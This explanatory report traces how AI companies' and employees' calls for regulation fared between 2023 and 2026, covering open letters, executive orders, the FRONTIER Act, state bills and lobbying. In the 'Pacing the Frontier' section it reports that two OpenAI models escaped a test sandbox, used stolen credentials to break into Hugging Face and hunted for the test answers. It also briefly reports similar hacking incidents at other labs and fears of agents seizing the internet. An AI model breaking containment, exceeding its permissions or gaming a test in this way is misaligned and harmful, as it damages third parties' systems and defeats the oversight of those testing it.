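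Most of the signers worried more about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies than about an apocalypse, which they didn't expect. Many of these fears stemmed from developers' inability to explain how their models worked. The signers agreed that AI needed significant regulation but disagreed on how much. Perilli wanted more scrutiny of how companies train their models but didn't want OpenAI to stop, while Vardi and others mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

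The sample is small, and signers who answer such an email may not be typical. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, when a pause already looked unlikely, so some people may have remembered being less hopeful than they were. But the interviews are a good reason not to assume that all 31,810 signers wanted a pause or feared extinction.

### One sentence from the executives

The Center for AI Safety avoided most of these disagreements by publishing a one-sentence statement. Its signers wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

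The extinction statement was more clearly a builders' warning than the pause letter, and critics were suspicious of it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes Meredith Whittaker's objection that some of the people calling for caution ran the companies and could have paused on their own. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

The executives didn't pause on their own, which competition could explain, but they also didn't ask for a law that would slow everyone down. They named no rule, threshold or agency. Being this vague made it easy for rival companies to sign, and it meant hardly any later policy could count as ignoring the executives.

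### Did the letters move governments in 2023?

Governments took several steps on AI in the months after the two letters. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including letting outsiders test their systems before release. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks. By May 2024 governments had also agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts.

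All of this also came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, Levy (2024) describes how Biden's science adviser brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, to show him the technology. Levy says the executive order happened because ChatGPT "had stunned the world".

Some of the work began even earlier. In the administration's early days, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, listed AI among the technology problems to tackle, though he put it last. The White House published a 73-page blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

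Reed gave his own account in *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. In the spring of 2023 he met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues. They warned him that AI would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code and imitate anyone's voice. Harris said that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. The meeting strengthened Reed's view that the technology could disrupt American life. He said the White House was worried about homemade bioweapons but "just as worried about what scammers can do."

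Other accounts describe different influences on Biden's AI executive order. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said the former president had helped with the policy. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2023) describes months of meetings, and a weekend when Biden watched a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI, but doesn't mention either letter.

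Officials may have had reasons to leave the letters out. Biden and Reed distrusted the big technology companies, so they probably would not have wanted to say that a statement from company heads had influenced them. At least one signer of the pause letter, Harris, did influence Reed, though apparently by talking to him in person.

Biden's executive order only partly matched the pause letter. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarks. Both measures resemble requests in the letter, but Biden's interest in watermarks came from his concern about fake images and sounds. The order didn't pause training or make developers liable for harm.

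There is better evidence from Europe that the letters had influence. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied publicly to the pause letter. They found some of it too alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised to include rules for general-purpose models in the Act. The final law contains such rules, though European governments had been working on some of them before the letter.

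British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement within days and announced the summit about a week after the statement appeared. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic shortly before it came out, and they may have persuaded him then.

Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, thought the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task" but hoped the British summit might lead to a slowdown. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the organisers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

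ChatGPT was probably the main reason governments acted in 2023, while the letters affected which dangers those governments discussed. ChatGPT alone could easily have led to rules on fraud and fake images. It's harder to see why 28 countries would have signed a declaration about catastrophic risks if prominent builders hadn't been warning about them.

Most of the results were weak. The companies' promises in July were voluntary, and the Bletchley declaration had no penalties either. The American executive order was binding, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows penalties for companies that refuse to comply. But a later president could cancel the order, and it lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) notes.

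### From the employees' letter to a whistleblower law

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, asked for much less than a pause. Eleven of the signers were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Dataconomy's *Another day another AI warning that authorities won't care* (2024). They wrote that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public didn't, and that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from speaking about it. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks weren't yet regulated.

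They asked AI companies, not legislators, for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- an anonymous way to report concerns
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who go public after other methods have failed

These signers had more to lose than most signers of the earlier letters, and several stayed anonymous. They published at a difficult time for OpenAI. The two leaders of one of its safety teams had recently left, and it had announced a new safety committee only the week before, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. In May, after press reports about its agreements with departing staff, OpenAI had already begun to release former employees from promises not to criticise it, so the letter did not cause that change.

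Parts of the request became law in California in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier developers. It forbids these companies to silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees can go to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers with the power to investigate. They don't have to show that the company broke a law, which fills the gap the letter's signers had complained about. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

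The protection is narrower than the signers wanted. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers. It also doesn't cover going to the press, which the letter's fourth request would have allowed as a last resort.

California legislators were already trying to put such protection into law before the letter appeared. The state senate had passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that protected whistleblowers, two weeks before the employees published. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. When its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, tried again early in 2025, whistleblower protection was one of the new bill's two main parts, and he added the duty to publish safety plans later. The letter probably helped him by showing that people inside the companies wanted protection and feared retaliation.

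This is some evidence that a narrow request is more likely to change policy than a broad one. The employees described a particular gap in the law, which legislators could fill with a few paragraphs. The pause letter's main request would have required rival companies, and probably rival countries, to stop together. Narrowness may not be the only reason, though. Protecting whistleblowers is also cheap and doesn't slow down research, so companies had less reason to fight it.

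### A ban without an end date

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than it had in its 2023 pause letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the signers also included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, which made the statement more of a public petition than a builders' warning.

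No government has adopted the ban. The signers didn't say who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how to measure public support. DuPont's 1975 promise was just as vague, but DuPont could keep producing CFCs while people argued about the evidence, whereas the ban would make AI companies wait until the argument ended.

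## What have AI companies' and employees' calls for limits changed in 2026?

In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies warned of extinction but proposed no rules to prevent it. In 2026 they asked an unsympathetic government for rules on their own products, including some binding ones. A few weeks after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios.

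By early December, these calls for limits had produced voluntary promises at most. Officials imposed the only mandatory federal restrictions because they feared what particular models could do.

### Mythos and the June order

In April, Anthropic said it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The news alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. By early May, the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before their release.

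Trump signed a much milder order on 2 June. Companies can choose to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order also required the agencies to create a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

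Anthropic's announcement appears to have influenced the administration, which changed course within weeks. The order deals mainly with the danger Anthropic had described. Anthropic's standing with officials can't explain the change, because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it only about two months before the White House began planning the order.

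The model's abilities probably persuaded officials more than the company's opinions did. Officials who distrust a company can still test its product, but a letter about future dangers depends on their trust in the signers' forecasts. Anthropic was also giving up sales by holding the model back, which made its warning easier to believe. But officials learned about the model's abilities from Anthropic, so it's hard to completely separate the influence of those abilities from that of the company's opinions.

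Officials would probably have faced the same problem soon even if Anthropic had said nothing. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, and Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have brought the order forward by weeks or months.

The order also required little of the government. Testing gives American agencies an early look at powerful hacking tools without making the country hold anything back. The nuclear physicists, too, had the most success with requests that didn't put their government at a military disadvantage.

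### How the order shrank

An earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump cancelled its signing in May, saying it could weaken American companies' lead over Chinese competitors.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI chief and still advised him from outside the White House. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some people wanted mandatory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary system, the 30-day limit and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause saying that the testing section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

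People close to a negotiation may exaggerate someone's part in it. But the clause is in the final text, and the May cancellation came after Sacks got involved, though Trump wasn't keen on the earlier version either. There is less evidence about what the AI companies did. In May, sources at several of them told Axios that the companies were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid harsher measures.

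Officials soon went further than the order, imposing restrictions in a form no company had asked for. Anthropic had to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency.

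### Three designs for a regulator

By July the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* likens each plan to an existing body.

| Author | Model for the regulator | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
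| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become mandatory |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage |

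All three wanted outsiders to test models before release and wanted the United States to set the terms. Critics feared this would lead to regulatory capture.

Amodei's plan was the most detailed. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because nobody yet knew exactly how the dangers would appear. Mythos changed this, and Amodei now wanted mandatory testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Qualified third parties would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

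Amodei welcomed the June order as an incremental step. But the government also restricted Anthropic's models that summer, apparently without the protections Amodei's plan would have required.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced a bill with Democratic support. H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, would apply to developers of the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements:

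- model cards, which describe a model and how it performed in tests
- a framework for managing risks
- independent audits
- reports of serious safety incidents
- continuing assessments, including of catastrophic risk

The bill would make a developer's duties depend on its size and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The chemical industry wanted the same kind of uniformity from Congress in 2016.

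Like the executives' plans, the bill requires independent evaluation, but this doesn't prove that the executives influenced it. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a broader one, the Great American AI Act. The requirements that Ripon Advance lists don't include a power to block a model's release, which was Amodei's boldest request.

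A security incident at OpenAI, disclosed in July, had a clearer effect on the debate over the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill because of the incident, and he pushed for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Other AI bills were also moving slowly. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

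### "Pacing the Frontier"

The OpenAI incident happened during a test of hacking skills. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, broke out of a closed test environment and found a previously unknown flaw that let them onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its models.

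On 28 July, about a week after the news broke, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

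The signers wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown later and check that every company was taking part, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause".

The letter had 1,134 signers at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. A count from the first evening appears in a newsletter by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

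| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares are approximate because the employee totals come from LinkedIn. They also understate support among senior staff, who were more likely to sign. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company seems to have signed.

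Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so most of the signers weren't defying their employers. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. The company had used a similar phrase before the 2023 pause letter, whose signers replied that this point had come.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter still understated the danger. The signers had written that a better future "is not guaranteed", but Soares said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because it could mean either a few escaped test models or the replacement of humanity.

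thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and sensible, because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. The executives' 2023 statement had done the reverse, naming extinction openly and asking for nothing in particular. Of the two, the 2026 letter gave officials more to act on, but it still didn't say which tools to build, who should build them or what they would cost.

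### September's call for a slowdown

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

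Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believed researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three parts, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

- Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
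- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly if guided by a company that was winning the race.

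Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, which could have slowed its own work, but it doesn't address what happens if its rivals don't slow down.

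Republicans weren't united. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role but ruled out a moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hacking. A bipartisan group led by Reps. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act at once, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office.

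In September, Congress had a frightening incident, eminent people asking for action and a draft bill, but Republican leaders had little desire to pass the bill. They did schedule a vote that week on a different bill, about who pays for the power lines and substations that data centres need. It had cleared committee 52 to 0, though it would only make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost. Saunders suggests that electricity costs were easier to legislate about because households could see what they stood to lose, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

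### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, just over two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should have:

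- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord creates no new legal duties but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

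The outside evaluation in the accord resembles Amodei's first step, though an auditor who visits a company sees less than one who works there every day. The companies' promise to stop their models hacking into systems in unintended ways almost certainly comes from the recent incidents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported some. The accord relies on promises, as Johnson and Sacks had recommended when they rejected Amodei's call.

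The election probably mattered too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Republicans faced midterm elections five weeks later. The accord let the president show concern without restricting the companies. Like President Clinton's voluntary climate programmes of 1993, it was a milder alternative to a law, and it might make one seem less urgent.

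The outside audits of the chemical industry's safety programme had no discernible effect, which is a reason not to expect much from these audits of AI companies. They could work better if the auditors test the models as well as management systems, but neither the government nor the public can penalise a company that ignores the findings.

### China and the midterm elections

Trump hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September. The United States then announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

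This is the closest any government has come to granting the July letter's request for an international effort. But a hotline for accidents doesn't help anyone verify a slowdown, and the accidents are a simpler explanation for the hotline than the letter is. Rivalry with China was Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down, but it also made talks with China necessary, because neither country would want to slow down alone.

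On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. AI had become a campaign issue, but candidates talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the result to the builders' warnings.

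The election may still do more than the warnings did to bring about the limits that AI companies and their employees have called for. Many members of the new Congress want AI regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### The proposals of November

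On 23 November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted a similar idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a company would need to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

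Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Roughly speaking, a model that gives the actual next word a one-in-ten chance, on average, has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower scores. A numerical limit would be much harder to reinterpret than a promise to act "at some point".

However, the number used to set a limit has to measure the right thing. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results and can become more capable without getting better at predicting text.

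Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day as Altman and Brockman. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

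Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. No government had acted on either company's proposals by 5 December, but the proposals had been public for less than a week.

### How far the requests got

The table places the year's outcomes on the five-step scale. The causes are judgements, and most outcomes had more than one.

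| Request or event | Official response by early December | Step reached | Probable main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos, April | Order for voluntary testing | Voluntary commitment | The model's hacking ability |
| New models with similar abilities, summer | Temporary restrictions on releases | Binding, but brief and improvised | The models' hacking ability |
| Executives' regulatory plans, by July | FRONTIER Act introduced but not law | Agenda change | Unclear; the bill came partly from an earlier one |
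| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Agenda change | Incidents and rivalry with China |
| Call for a slowdown, September | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Incidents and the coming election |
| Proposals of 30 November | None | No effect so far | – |

The statements probably had their greatest effect on which remedies officials discussed. Without them, the incidents might have led only to better computer security, and the accord might not have included outside evaluators. The statements also made it harder to argue that the industry opposed all regulation. But the executives couldn't persuade the White House to require even outside testing.

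Several requests remain unmet. No government appears to have limited how fast companies may improve their models, required a waiting period before a model helps build its successor, or capped AI's abilities relative to people's. Congress hasn't created a federal agency that can block a dangerous model, or required companies to accept embedded evaluators. It also hasn't given companies legal permission to slow down together, though Saunders notes that members had already drafted an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted.

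The July letter's main request, for research into ways of verifying a slowdown, has also not yet been granted. It would be one of the least disruptive requests to grant, because the research wouldn't give China an advantage or require any company to stop work. But a president who funded it would be admitting that the country might one day need to slow down, and Trump has dismissed that idea.

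## Did the AI companies lobby and act as their statements said?

The heads of the leading AI companies have asked for regulation in testimony, essays and open letters. Their companies have also lobbied the people who write the rules, and their executives have paid for election campaigns. A few have given up money or time for safety. A company's conduct is often a better guide than its statements to the rules it would accept.

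### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. But OpenAI had been asking the EU for lighter rules since 2022, according to European Commission documents that Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

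OpenAI lobbied over which systems the EU's AI Act should class as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2022 three of its employees told Commission officials they were worried that the label would cover general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks. In a seven-page white paper that September, the company argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

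OpenAI also wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, for example when a system drafts exam questions for a person to check. And it wanted to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Makers of large "foundation models" got a shorter list of duties instead, including risk assessments. But Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so it's hard to know how much OpenAI's white paper contributed.

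OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a lot since then. The timing partly supports OpenAI's defence, because the white paper came before ChatGPT and about eight months before Altman's tour. Altman could also want licences for very powerful systems and light rules for GPT-3 without contradicting himself. However, licensing future systems would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, while the high-risk label would have applied to products it already sold.

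Altman was also much less keen on regulation when a specific law was proposed. The month he testified to the Senate, he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its precautions but objected as soon as anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

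### Four state bills

American states have since proposed several laws for frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newer ones.

| Bill | Main requirements | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety and security protocols for models costing over $100 million to develop | Vetoed in September 2024 |
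| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |

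SB 1047 divided the companies most clearly. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists. Anthropic wanted to limit penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to remove a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought a lot of computing power.

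The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted many of these changes. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this".

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill and said it supported federal regulation instead. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reports that Google and Meta had also written to him with concerns, and that Meta warned the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill.

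There are good reasons to prefer one national rule, but OpenAI's argument was weakened because Congress was not close to passing one. In 2024 the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no rule. Anthropic's position was more mixed. It helped a binding bill advance while its main competitor opposed it, but it also asked legislators to remove the regulator and much of the state's power to act before a disaster. Anthropic may have sincerely believed that nobody yet knew which precautions to require, but its preferred version would also cost it less.

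SB 53 required less, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. Anthropic gave up little by doing so, since it already published a safety framework. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so it could have complied with little new work.

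New York Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act while an industry campaign group was raising money, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. She signed a weaker version in December 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Five weeks earlier, Amodei had called for companies to slow down. The draft dismayed AI safety advocates. It was in several ways less strict than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress.

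Both bills would require outside evaluators to check the largest developers for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

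The draft also made it difficult to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

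The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In his plan from the summer, Amodei had compared the regulator to the agency that certifies aircraft. An aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe before selling it, but under the draft the government would have to show that a model was dangerous.

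The two bills were closer on preemption. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and leave child-safety laws alone. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the draft did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the draft's rules proved too weak, only Congress could have strengthened them.

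Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. But he thinks the rest of the draft shows that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly that members of Congress had wanted to see Anthropic's existing proposals as a bill. He said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

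Cimino accepted some of the criticism. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough", and that Anthropic would revise it to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that companies can shut down a model. He defended the use of courts, saying that the power to stop a model is large and officials could abuse it, but agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody could use the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

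Cimino compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objected that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should block the model first and argue in court afterwards. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about the model.

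Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary power, because the administration had already blacklisted the company and restricted its newest models. A law that only a court can enforce would give some protection against an official with a grudge, but it would protect a reckless company just as well. Congress could instead have let an independent agency block a model immediately and given the company a quick appeal. The draft's weak rules for evaluators are harder to explain as a defence against political abuse, because licensing auditors doesn't give the president a way to punish the companies they audit.

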